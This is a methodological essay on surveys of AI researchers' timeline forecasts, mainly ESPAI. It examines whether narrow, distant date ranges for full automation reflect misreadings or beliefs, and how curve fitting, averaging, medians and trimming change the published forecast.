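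Grace and colleagues appear to keep odd answers as long as a person could believe them. They also kept all the surprising answers of exactly 0% and 100% to the questions about the causes of AI progress, although they suspected that some came from misunderstanding.

There is a good argument for this restraint. If a team removes dates it finds implausible, its own view of AI shapes a survey meant to measure other people's views. The argument is weaker for narrow ranges than for late dates, because an analyst can doubt that anyone knows the date of full automation to within a decade without having an opinion about which decade it will be.

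The survey's questions about possible AI scenarios and about the traits of future systems let respondents answer "I don't understand". The team removed between 2 and 22 such answers for each scenario and between 2 and 18 for each trait. The milestone questions have no such option. The 2022 questionnaire includes an optional box for comments on how the respondent interpreted the timing questions, but the published cleaning rules don't use these comments.

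### How other surveys handle it

A survey can avoid the problem by not asking for dates. In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers about their values and their hopes for the technology (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports more than 4,000 respondents. Tech Brew (2025), describing what appears to be the same survey, reports that 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question mentioned no timeline, so nobody could answer it with a narrow, far-off date range. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and someone who expects it in five hundred could both agree.

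AI Impacts writes that this survey "apparently" excluded 20% of its completed responses, but doesn't give the reasons. That figure isn't comparable to ESPAI's 7.6%, because ESPAI's filters remove single answers and usually keep the person, while the London figure refers to whole questionnaires. A team might discard a questionnaire because the person answered too fast or turned out not to be an AI researcher, which has little to do with misreading a question. Without the reasons for the exclusions, the 20% doesn't show whether one team was stricter about misunderstanding than the other.

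LEAP responded to confusion about its item on students' use of AI by excluding the whole item. The organisers didn't have to guess who had misread it, but they also lost the answers of any panelists who had understood it. This approach works only when the organisers notice the problem, and they would have no reason to drop a question because a few respondents gave odd ranges. Those few are easier to find in LEAP because its panelists explain their forecasts in writing and stay on the panel from month to month.

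AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. Its October 2025 FAQ described the results as "coming soon", and they do not appear to have come out since, so it isn't known whether the team has changed its rules. Adamczewski says AI Impacts plans to use his public code for future editions. If that code covers the data cleaning as well as the curves, readers will be able to check how the team orders its repairs and treats identical dates.

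## What evidence can separate a misreading from a belief

An analyst can't tell from the dates alone why a respondent answered 95, 100 and 105 years. One respondent may have added 80 years for society to adopt the technology. Another may really expect full automation in about a century, and a third may have picked 100 and then added and subtracted five years. Even the third answer fits the instructions, because AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire asks people for their "current best guesses".

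### How much a tight, distant answer proves

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 people answer the FAOL question and 5% misread it. Of those 100 people, 60% (60 people) give a narrow, far-off date range. Of the 1,900 who read the question correctly, 5% (95 people) also give one, some from belief and some from overconfidence. An analyst who flags every such answer would flag 155, of which 60, or 39%, are misreadings. People who misread the question are 12 times as likely to give such an answer, but most of the flagged answers come from people who understood it, because there are so many more of them.

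The share of flagged answers that are misreadings depends heavily on how often people who understand the question give such answers. If 1% of them do, 76% of the flagged answers are misreadings, but if 10% do, only 24% are. Nobody has measured this rate, so two analysts can reasonably disagree about whether a flagged answer reflects a misreading or a belief.

By the same calculation, the odds that a flagged answer is a misreading are 60 to 95, a probability of about 39%. If a new piece of evidence is twice as common among misreadings as among the other flagged answers, it doubles those odds. Raising the probability to 90% would take evidence about 14 times as common among misreadings. Few single checks are that strong. Several weaker ones can be enough together, but only if they don't all pick up the same thing, such as general carelessness.

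### The same person's other answers

A respondent who answers the FAOL question in the fixed-probabilities framing can give up to ten sets of three dates, one for each of four occupations, an occupation they expect to be among the last automated, FAOL, and four narrower tasks. All the sets use the same format, so an analyst can compare them directly.

A person's answers on the narrower tasks show whether they give tight ranges for everything. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, between 11 and 26 people gave dates for each of 22 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. For every milestone, the median 90% date was between 2.7 and 10 times the median 10% date. The two medians were calculated separately, but they suggest that a ratio of 1.2 for folding laundry would be unusual. Someone who gives ratios like that for every task probably gives narrow ranges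 out of habit, and their FAOL answer needs no special explanation.

The analyst should also compare the gaps in years, because the ratios alone would not show whether someone used the same step for every milestone. Someone who always used a five-year step would have an ordinary ratio for laundry and a tight one only for FAOL.

#### Calendar years

If a respondent typed 2035 for truck drivers and then 60, 70 and 80 for FAOL, the FAOL numbers probably mean 2060, 2070 and 2080. Only a misreading predicts this pattern. Analysts need the original answers to see it, because the survey team's correction converts 2035 to 12 years.

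Two-digit years are harder to spot, but a respondent's other answers can help. Anyone typing two-digit calendar years for future events in 2023 would not have entered a number below 23. Grace and colleagues report that, in the 2023 forecast, all but six of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, so most respondents should have typed several small numbers. A respondent who answered 3, 8 and 15 for one of the tasks understood by then that the boxes were for a number of years, not a calendar year. That makes a two-digit slip in their FAOL answer less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the FAOL question comes several pages earlier and they could have corrected themselves in between.

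#### Full automation before a single occupation

FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, so its date at any given probability must be at least as late as the date for any single occupation at the same probability. If someone answers 30, 80 and 200 years for surgeons and 95, 100 and 105 for FAOL, they give a 90% chance that every job will be automatable within 105 years, but don't give surgeons a 90% chance until year 200. These answers can't both be right, and the contradiction comes from the narrow FAOL range.

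A person who had worked out a belief about full automation shouldn't make this mistake, so making it is evidence against a considered belief. It doesn't show what went wrong, because the person might have misread the question or made up each answer separately.

#### Late occupations and ordinary tasks

The questionnaire defines a task as feasible once a leading lab could get AI to do it in under a year, even if no lab wants to, so the task questions are hard to mistake for questions about adoption. The occupation questions are also about feasibility, but "truck driver" and "surgeon" bring real workplaces to mind. A respondent who was thinking about adoption should therefore give late dates for the occupations but ordinary dates for the tasks.

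Retail sales is a useful comparison because few people expect AI to take long to do it. In Adamczewski's summary of the 2023 answers, about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a 50% date of 20 years or less. A respondent who gave 70 years for shop workers and 5 for folding laundry may have been thinking about when shops would replace their staff, or may believe that selling things to people is much harder than folding clothes.

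A late FAOL date alongside early task dates is weaker evidence of a misreading. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation between how late respondents put human-level machine intelligence and how late they put the narrower milestones, though each respondent dated only three of those milestones, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. If the same holds for FAOL, people who expect it late often still expect some tasks to be automated soon, and giving both dates doesn't suggest they misread the question.

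| What the analyst finds | If the person misread | If the person believes it | If the person was overconfident or improvising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight ranges for near tasks | only if the mistake affected every answer | not expected | expected |
| The same gap in years for every milestone | not expected | not expected | expected |
| A calendar year in another answer | expected, if that was the mistake | no more than usual | no more than usual |
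| FAOL dated before a single occupation | possible | not expected | possible |
| Late occupations, ordinary tasks | expected, if the person had adoption in mind | possible | no clear prediction |

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose that 40% of the flagged people who misread the question fail a check, compared with 10% of the other flagged people (both figures are again invented). A failure then raises the probability of a misreading from 39% to 72%, while a pass lowers it only to 30%.

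### Written reasons

A respondent's own explanation could settle whether they misread the question. "Unions will never allow it" suggests they took the question to be about adoption, while "six hard problems, about 15 years each" suggests they believe the dates they gave. "Just a guess" suggests they made up an answer on the spot.

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for AI progress in 2025 included a question about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. Annualized revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the revenue earned that year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the correct figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters who thought the question was about total revenue for 2025 would have guessed too low, so a misreading could explain the error.

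Epoch AI looked for this mistake in the 33 rationales forecasters wrote for the question. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to full-year revenue. The other 22 were too vague to classify, with remarks such as wanting to "extrapolate previous trends". Epoch AI cautiously concludes that most respondents probably read the question correctly.

The written rationales may be weak evidence of how common misreading is. Two of the 11 clear rationales (18%) showed a misreading, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. People who explain themselves clearly may also read more carefully than those who don't. Of the 317 people who answered the revenue question, only about one in ten left a rationale, and about one in 30 left a clear one.

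At those rates, comments would do little to explain narrow, far-off date ranges. If a survey had 20 such answers, on average two would come with a written reason, and fewer than one of those reasons would be clear. Surveys that require an explanation, as LEAP does, would do better, but two-thirds of the explanations might still be vague.

A rationale can also reveal a misreading that made no difference. Eli Lifland pointed out that the survey gave forecasters a current annualized figure of $4.7 billion. Anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have reached an annualized forecast, whatever they thought the term meant. Epoch AI thinks the forecasts were low mainly because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many forecasters expected it to double or triple.

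The forecasters' ranges fit that account. Some forecasters gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On the revenue question, only 58% of these ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% on the six other questions with ranges. If a general habit of giving narrow ranges had caused the misses, the hit rates on the other questions should have been about as low. Something about the revenue question was different, but the hit rates can't show whether it was the wording or the growth.

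Forecasters' rationales sometimes show that their answers were improvised. Another question concerned RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems on which the average score can't exceed about 1.82. Some people forecast higher scores, and Epoch AI suspects from their rationales that they hadn't considered the limit. Those who forecast low scores tended to give little reasoning, such as calling the number "a naive guess".

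#### What ESPAI respondents wrote

The 2022 ESPAI questionnaire has two optional text boxes after the FAOL question. One invites comments on how the respondent interpreted the questions, and the other asks which considerations were important. The second may be more useful for detecting misreadings, because people who don't know they have misread a question have no reason to comment on their interpretation. They may still mention laws, unions or customers among their considerations.

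The occupation that FAOL respondents name as one of the last to be automated may also help show whether they misread the question. Someone who writes "judge" may be thinking about what society will permit, while "mathematician" suggests technical difficulty. In 2023 the most common categories were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Most of these are compatible with a correct reading, but a job title is a weak clue, since a respondent might name "surgeon" because the work is difficult or because patients would refuse a machine.

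### Asking the same person again

In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them could be matched to their earlier answers about HLMI. Their combined forecast put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI 14 years later than in 2016, but the change was not statistically significant.

Among the 22 people who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% in 2016 to 10% in 2019, a change that was significant in one test. The 27 people who gave dates showed no clear change. Their median dates were 17, 47 and 97 years away in 2016, and 20, 40 and 100 years away in 2019.

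The average 90% date of those 27 people, however, fell from 11,315 years to 625, while the median hardly moved. These averages mean that at least one person gave a 90% date more than 20,000 years away in 2016, and that nobody gave one more than 17,000 years away in 2019. So at least one respondent cut an extreme date by thousands of years. They may have misread the question the first time, typed a huge number to mean "never", or changed their mind over three eventful years. The published figures fit all three explanations.

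Someone who gives the same answer twice didn't make a typing slip, but they may still have misread the question. A person who misreads "full automation" as a question about adoption will probably do so again when they see the same words.

Comparing answers from different years can help test whether a tight range reflects a belief. A respondent who sincerely expected full automation 95, 100 or 105 years from 2016 should have answered 92, 97 and 102 in 2019, because the same dates were three years closer. Someone who had improvised, or who had entered calendar years in short form, such as 95 for 2095, might well give the same numbers again. An identical answer three years later is therefore evidence against a belief about particular dates, but only mild evidence, because people round and few would bother to change 100 to 97.

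Asking again after only a month would leave less time for AI news to change people's minds, but more of them would remember their first answers. The group would also have to be much larger. If about 8% of respondents give narrow, far-off ranges, as in the invented example, a group of 27 would include only about two of them.

### Showing respondents what their answer implies

ESPAI respondents typed numbers into text boxes and, as Adamczewski notes, never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to them. They had no chance to object that it didn't describe their view. A survey could give them one immediately, with a message such as:

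"You give full automation at most a 10% chance of arriving in the next 95 years, and an 80% chance in the ten years after that. Is this what you mean?"

Survey designers call a message like this a soft check, because the respondent can keep the answer. Respondents who mistyped should correct the answer, and those who sincerely believe it should confirm it. Of those who improvised, some might see that ten years is too narrow and widen the range, while others might press "yes" to get to the next page.

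The message wouldn't reveal that someone was thinking about adoption, because it describes that person's view correctly. A follow-up question about meaning, known as a probe, could reveal this, for example by asking whether the dates refer to when someone could build the machines or to when employers will use them. AI Impacts already has test respondents talk through their understanding of the questions before launch. A probe in the live survey would collect similar information from the people whose answers enter the forecast.

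Both methods can change the answers they are meant to check. If only people with unusual answers see the message, they may take it as a hint that they are wrong and give a more ordinary answer. A sincere sceptic would then look like someone who had made a mistake. The survey should therefore show the same kind of message to a random sample of people with ordinary answers. If 50% of respondents with narrow, far-off ranges change their dates and 30% of the others do, only the difference of 20 percentage points is associated with giving a narrow, far-off range. The team should also keep the original numbers so that other analysts can see what changed after the message.

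### Changing the question at random

A survey can also give different wordings to random groups and compare how many narrow, distant ranges each group gives. A wording that prevents the misreading should make these ranges rarer if the misreading causes them, but should make no difference if people believe them. Overconfident answers should stay distant under a clearer definition, though their ranges may widen if the survey changes how it asks for a range.

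Each version has to target one suspected cause:

- To test for calendar years, the form could convert each entry as people type it, so that "60" brings up "the year 2083".
- To test for adoption, the survey could first ask when employers will have replaced all workers, and then ask when machines could do so.
- To test for overprecision, it could ask for the 10% and 90% dates before the 50% date, so that people don't start from a single best guess.

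The questionnaire already contains one accidental comparison. The first four occupations appear in a grid with "years until" only in the column headings, while each FAOL box has the word "years" beside it. If respondents enter calendar years more often in the grid, the labels beside the boxes probably help. But everyone sees the grid first, so people may also have learned the format by the time they reach FAOL. Randomly assigning where the labels appear would separate these two explanations.

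In ESPAI's framing experiment, people who gave dates put HLMI much sooner than people who gave probabilities, and *Forecasting AI Progress* found the same effect in 2019. (It reports that giving dates made forecasts 57% shorter, but the underlying figure is on a logarithmic scale and works out at about 43%.) The wording clearly affects the answers, but this doesn't show that either group misread the question, since people can understand both versions and still reason differently about them. A change in answers would be better evidence of misreading if the new wording only clarified the definition and kept the same format.

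The experiment would have to be large. In the invented example, 7.75% of all respondents gave tight, distant answers. A wording that prevented every misreading would lower that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a survey would need about 1,200 people for each wording. The 2023 survey had only about 390 fixed-probabilities answers to the FAOL question in total. Pooling several editions would help, as would giving the question to more respondents. Even then, the experiment would estimate how many of these answers come from misreading, but it wouldn't identify which ones.

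### A check that anyone could run now

The anonymised 2023 answers are public, and Adamczewski has published code along with the source data. AI Impacts describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical to those of 2022, so the earlier questionnaire is a good guide to what respondents saw. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the thresholds before looking at the answers, for instance 10% dates of at least 30, 50 and 100 years and ratios of at most 1.25, 1.5 and 2. Report the count for every combination.
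2. Take the fixed-probabilities answers as people typed them, if the public files preserve them. Set aside every "never", and count three identical dates separately.
3. For each tight, distant FAOL answer, collect the same person's dates for the occupations and tasks. Look for calendar years, dates in the wrong order, and full automation before a single occupation. Note whether any number is below 23.
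4. Run the same checks on people whose FAOL answers are equally distant but wide, with a 90% date more than three times the 10% date. If they make just as many mistakes, the mistakes don't explain the tight ranges.
5. Compare each person's ratios and gaps in years across all their milestones, to find those who give narrow ranges or use the same step everywhere.
6. If the files include the written comments, have two people classify them without seeing the dates, and report how many they couldn't classify.

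The comparison in step 4 matters most. Suppose a fifth of the respondents who gave narrow, far-off date ranges contradicted themselves. Without the comparison, an analyst might blame misreading, even if sceptics in general contradict themselves just as often.

The procedure could show that some answers are probably slips and that others come from a habit of giving narrow ranges, but it would probably leave a third group unexplained. For example, a respondent might give wide, sensible ranges for four tasks, name "surgeon" as one of the last jobs to be automated, answer 95, 100 and 105 years for both surgeons and full automation, and write no comment. This person may believe those dates, may have been thinking about when hospitals will accept robot surgeons, or may have improvised numbers for one question and copied them into the next. An outside analyst can't tell which from the public data,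 and can't ask the respondent because the data are anonymous.

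## What keeping or dropping these answers does to the published forecast

A survey team that can't tell why someone answered 95, 100 and 105 years still has to decide whether to count the answer. The effect of that decision depends on how the team combines answers and which part of the combined forecast people read. A few very late answers can move the 90% date centuries later while leaving the 50% date almost unchanged.

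### From three dates to one curve

To build its aggregate forecast, the ESPAI team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, which gives that person's probability for every future year, and then averages those probabilities year by year. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts combined 1,714 curves for HLMI and 774 for FAOL this way. Fitting curves lets the team use both framings, since it can't average one person's dates with another person's probabilities.

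An analyst who had only dates could average those instead, and might get a very different forecast. Suppose two respondents each expect a constant hazard, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100. After 10 years, their probabilities are 50% and 7%, which average to 28%. The averaged probability reaches 50% after 26 years, but the average of their medians is 55 years.

Averaging dates works badly on real answers because dates have no upper limit. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median 50% date for HLMI is 20 years away and the mean is 1,310 years away, even though about 85% of respondents answered 50 years or less. With about 860 answers, one answer of a million years would add nearly 1,200 years to the mean. No early answer could offset that, since changing one answer from 20 years to zero would lower the mean by just over a week.

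A few "never" entries push the mean 90% date to about 457,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this, because a person who answers "never" three times counts as 0% in every year on the chart.

Averaging dates can also turn a disagreement into a false consensus. If one respondent answers 8, 9 and 10 years and another answers 95, 100 and 105, the averages are 51.5, 54.5 and 57.5 years, a narrow range that both respondents consider almost impossible. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a curve that climbs to 50% within about a decade, stays flat for about eighty years, and then climbs again. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the same contrast with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging the probabilities keeps both humps, while averaging the values at each probability gives a single hump between them.

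The other common choice is the median. With an odd number of respondents, the median of the probabilities and the median of the dates give the same result. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but hadn't looked for a proof. For steadily rising curves, the proof is short. The median probability in a given year is at least 30%, for example, exactly when more than half the respondents give at least 30% by then. Those are the respondents whose 30% date falls in or before that year, so the median 30% date does too. With an even number of respondents, the median is the average of the two middle values, so the results can differ, but with hundreds of answers the difference is usually tiny.

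### What the curve fitting changes

The ESPAI team fits a gamma curve to each answer. The model in which a milestone needs several research stages with equal constant hazards gives the same kind of curve, except that a gamma curve also allows a fractional number of stages. The curve has only two parameters, roughly the number of stages and their length, so it can match two of a respondent's three points exactly but usually not all three.

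A gamma curve can closely fit a narrow, far-off range. With a shape parameter of about 650, it matches 95, 100 and 105 years almost perfectly, so the fitting leaves the answer almost unchanged.

The curve fits some other answers poorly. The original method minimises the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. Adamczewski found that, in the worst cases, the fitted curve matched two points closely and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. In the example where a respondent's 90% became 99.98%, the curve's odds were 777 times the respondent's.

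The choice of curve barely affects the aggregate. Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, several other standard families of curves, and "flexible" curves of his own that pass through all three points, and none had a dramatic effect. He suggests that most of the gamma fits were good enough, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

Arithmetic may be part of the explanation. Raising one person's probability from 90% to 99.98% adds about 0.006 percentage points to an average over 1,714 people. Even if 15% of respondents made errors of that size, all in the same direction, the average would move by only 1.5 points.

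### Ten answers two thousand years away

Suppose 90 respondents give forecasts with a constant hazard and a median of 20 years. Another ten enter the calendar years 2040, 2050 and 2060, and the team fails to correct them, so they are recorded as waits of about two thousand years. The table shows the combined forecast, in years from the survey.

| How the team combines the answers | 50% date | 80% date | 90% date |
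|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 90 ordinary answers | 20 | 46 | 66 |
| All 100, averaging probabilities | 23 | 63 | about 2,000 |
| All 100, taking the median | 20 | 46 | 66 |
| All 100, averaging dates | 223 | 247 | 266 |

When the team averages probabilities, the ten mistaken answers count as 0% for the first two thousand years or so. Until those answers start to rise, the average can't exceed 90%, however sure the other ninety respondents become. Keeping the ten answers hardly changes the 50% date, because the ninety need to average only 56% instead of 50%. For the overall average to reach 80%, the ninety must average 89%, which takes 17 years longer than reaching 80%.

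Averaging dates distorts the forecast much more. It puts the 10% date 207 years away and the 90% date only about 1.3 times as far away. The group's forecast would count as tight and distant under the working rule, although nine in ten respondents gave wide ranges beginning about three years away.

The example makes the median look more robust than it is, because the ninety respondents agree exactly. Suppose instead that their medians run from 5 to 80 years, spread evenly on a scale where each step doubles the wait. Adding the ten mistaken answers then moves the median curve's 50% date from 20 to about 23 years, and its 90% date from 66 to about 78. So the median doesn't fully remove the effect of bad answers, but it does prevent the jump to two thousand years.

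#### The 80% date for full automation

The real FAOL forecast also has a very late upper end. When Adamczewski recomputed it by the original method, it reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843, 820 years after the survey. Averaged across respondents, the remaining fifth of the probability is that FAOL happens even later or never.

This resembles the invented example, but it could arise without anyone misreading the question. In the fixed-probabilities framing, at least 85% of respondents put their 90% date within 500 years. If the fitted curves follow those answers, the average probability in that half of the sample is above 76% by 2523, and probably well above. So much of the remaining doubt about 2843 probably comes from the fixed-years half, where most respondents gave low probabilities and nobody had to give a probability for later centuries.

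The curve fitting matters more for those respondents, because many gamma curves fit three answers of 0% equally well. One might reach 80% after 100 years and another after 10,000. The date of 2843 may partly reflect which of these curves the software produced, so readers shouldn't treat it as a date that many experts believe.

### What the median hides

Averaging the answers and taking their median can give very different headline dates. Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight, and took the median. The resulting curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Averaging the answers to each question gives later 80% dates, 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. He rates the numerical impact of using the median as high and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

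The median works least well when opinion is divided, as it seems to be for FAOL. Suppose 55 respondents have a constant hazard with a median of 20 years, and the other 45 each answer 95, 100 and 105 years. The median curve reaches 50% after 20 years, as it would if the 45 had never taken part. If six people then switch to the later view, the 50% date jumps to 100 years. With averaging, the same switch moves the 50% date from 69 years to about 94.

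If the experts' curves never cross, the median forecast is the middle expert's curve. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) describes this lack of diversity as the median's main drawback and argues for a method that draws on every expert. With three experts, that method takes the earliest third of the forecast from the expert with the earliest dates, the middle third from the next expert, and the last third from the expert with the latest dates.

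*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that averaging experts' probabilities produces a curve that is too wide if each expert's range is about as wide as it should be. But the plain average can work well when experts are overconfident, because their disagreement restores some of the width their own ranges lack. Laboratory subjects usually give ranges that are too narrow, so this is a reasonable defence of ESPAI's method.

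Averaging dates produces narrower forecasts, which could help if people's ranges weren't already too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites research in which this method did better when individual forecasts had large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns that averaging dates can make the group forecast too narrow when the individual ones are, and proposes a compromise between the two kinds of averaging. Averaging dates is still unsafe for ESPAI, where a single answer of a million years could distort the average.

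A method that gives more weight to extreme probabilities would be even more sensitive to narrow, distant answers. One such method converts each probability to odds and takes the geometric mean. Suppose 99 respondents give a milestone a 50% chance within 20 years, and one answers 95, 100 and 105 years. A gamma curve fitted to that one answer gives the milestone a chance of around 1 in 10^230 within 20 years. The geometric mean of the odds would then give a group probability of about 0.5%, compared with 49.5% for an ordinary average.

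Adamczewski couldn't use this method directly on the ESPAI data, because in nearly every year many of the fitted probabilities were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. He tried replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones first, and found that the ordinary average behaved roughly as if nobody could go below 10% or above 90%. He considers that a severe limit, since the survey itself asks for dates at 10% and 90%.

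Other surveys leave out the ranges when they report a headline date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's 50% date, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the median of the forecasters' medians. A narrow range therefore gives nobody extra influence, and part of any difference between these forecasts and ESPAI's may come from how the answers are combined.

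### Dropping answers from one side only

When AI is advancing quickly, an analyst may distrust distant answers and want to remove the most extreme ones. Suppose 80 respondents give forecasts with a constant hazard and a median of 20 years, ten give narrow ranges around 3 years, and ten give narrow ranges around 150 years. The table shows how each possible filter changes the averaged curve.

| Answers kept | 50% date | 80% date | 90% date |
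|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 | 60 | about 145 |
| All except the distant ten | 17 | 43 | 63 |
| All except the near ten | 24 | 66 | about 145 |
| Only the middle 80 | 20 | 46 | 66 |

Dropping only the ten distant answers moves the forecast three years earlier, even if all ten were mistakes. The ten near answers may be just as overconfident, but they stay in the data with nothing to balance them. An analyst who dropped only the near answers could report an expected wait of 24 years from the same survey.

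Early answers can look just as strange as late ones. In the comments on *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about Adamczewski's analysis, one reader objected that at least a quarter of the experts were apparently certain of full automation by 2103, and doubted that they were really experts. Another assumed these experts were overconfident. Readers would probably choose different answers to remove depending on how soon they expect AI.

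Dropping both groups leaves the 50% date at 20 years but lowers the 80% date from 60 years to 46 and the 90% date from about 145 to 66, because it removes the ten people who expected a very long wait. If those people meant their answers, the filtered forecast understates the chance of a very long wait.

A rule that treats near and distant answers alike can also move the 50% date. If four of the tight answers were near and 16 were distant, dropping all 20 would move the date from 25 years to 20 years. That correction is right if the tight answers are mistakes, but it discards real opinions if they aren't.

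#### How far the ESPAI forecasts could move

Based on the published summaries, dropping these answers could change the HLMI forecast only slightly. At the 50-year threshold, an analyst could flag at most about 7.5% of all answers as distant (15% of the fixed-probabilities half). Even if all of them were tight, dropping them would raise the average probability for 2047 from 50% to at most about 54%. Judging by how steeply the curve rises, the 50% date would come roughly two to four years earlier. That shift is small compared with the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys or the 17-year gap between the two framings.

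For FAOL, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Someone who answered 60, 70 and 80 years counts as tight and distant under the working rule, but is almost sure that full automation will be possible by 2116, when the published forecast reaches 50%. Dropping that answer would make the forecast later, though an analyst might expect the opposite. Dropping an answer of 95, 100 and 105 years would make it earlier, because that respondent gives full automation very little chance by 2116.

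### Fixing the rule and showing its effect

A team is less tempted to favour one side if it chooses its rule before seeing the answers, as Grace and colleagues did with their preregistered analysis. But a preregistered rule can still be lopsided. For example, removing every answer with a 10% date more than 100 years away would make the forecast earlier, even if the team chose that rule in advance.

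A rule that treats both ends alike is easier to defend. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) discusses exterior trimming, in which the analyst drops a set proportion of the outermost forecasts before combining the rest. It reports that earlier research found this can correct an average forecast that is too wide because the individual forecasts are centred far apart. But for FAOL, much of that width may be real disagreement, which a survey of opinion ought to show.

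ESPAI already uses a rule like this in one statistical test. To check whether the fixed-probabilities dates had changed between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares averages after setting aside the same share of the highest and lowest answers in each group. The shift to earlier dates was statistically significant for both HLMI and FAOL. An ordinary comparison of means would have depended mostly on the few "never" entries.

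Teams can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their dates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the results of the 2024 survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team received 2,052 responses but removed 23% of them, leaving 1,580, because it had invited those people by mistake. The rule depends on who should have been invited, so the team could not use it to select for early or late dates. The new forecast reaches 50% in 2042 for HLMI and in 2098 for FAOL.

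No comparable rule exists for narrow, distant answers, because the dates themselves make them suspicious. A team could come closer to one by removing respondents who showed confusion elsewhere in the survey, such as those who dated full automation before the automation of surgeons. It would have to apply the same check to everyone, including respondents who gave early dates.

Whatever rule a team chooses, it can publish the forecast both with and without the flagged answers. A useful report would give the 10%, 50%, 80% and 90% dates for each version, and add a version without the equally narrow ranges that fall on early dates. In the example with 80 ordinary respondents, the 50% date stays between 17 and 24 years away whichever group the team drops, while the 90% date ranges from 63 to about 145 years away.

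Publishing only a 50% date would hide most of that difference. Adamczewski recommends always giving at least two points on the curve and shading the area that contains the middle half of respondents' own curves. In his combined forecast, the shaded area runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048. The shading shows how much respondents disagree, but it wouldn't show the effect of removing a tenth of them.

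The 95% confidence band on ESPAI's published charts doesn't show this either. It estimates how much the average might differ if the team had surveyed a different sample of similar researchers. The 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 one because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean respondents had come to agree. If one researcher in ten misreads a question, a larger survey will have the same proportion of misread answers, and the band will narrow around an average that still includes them.
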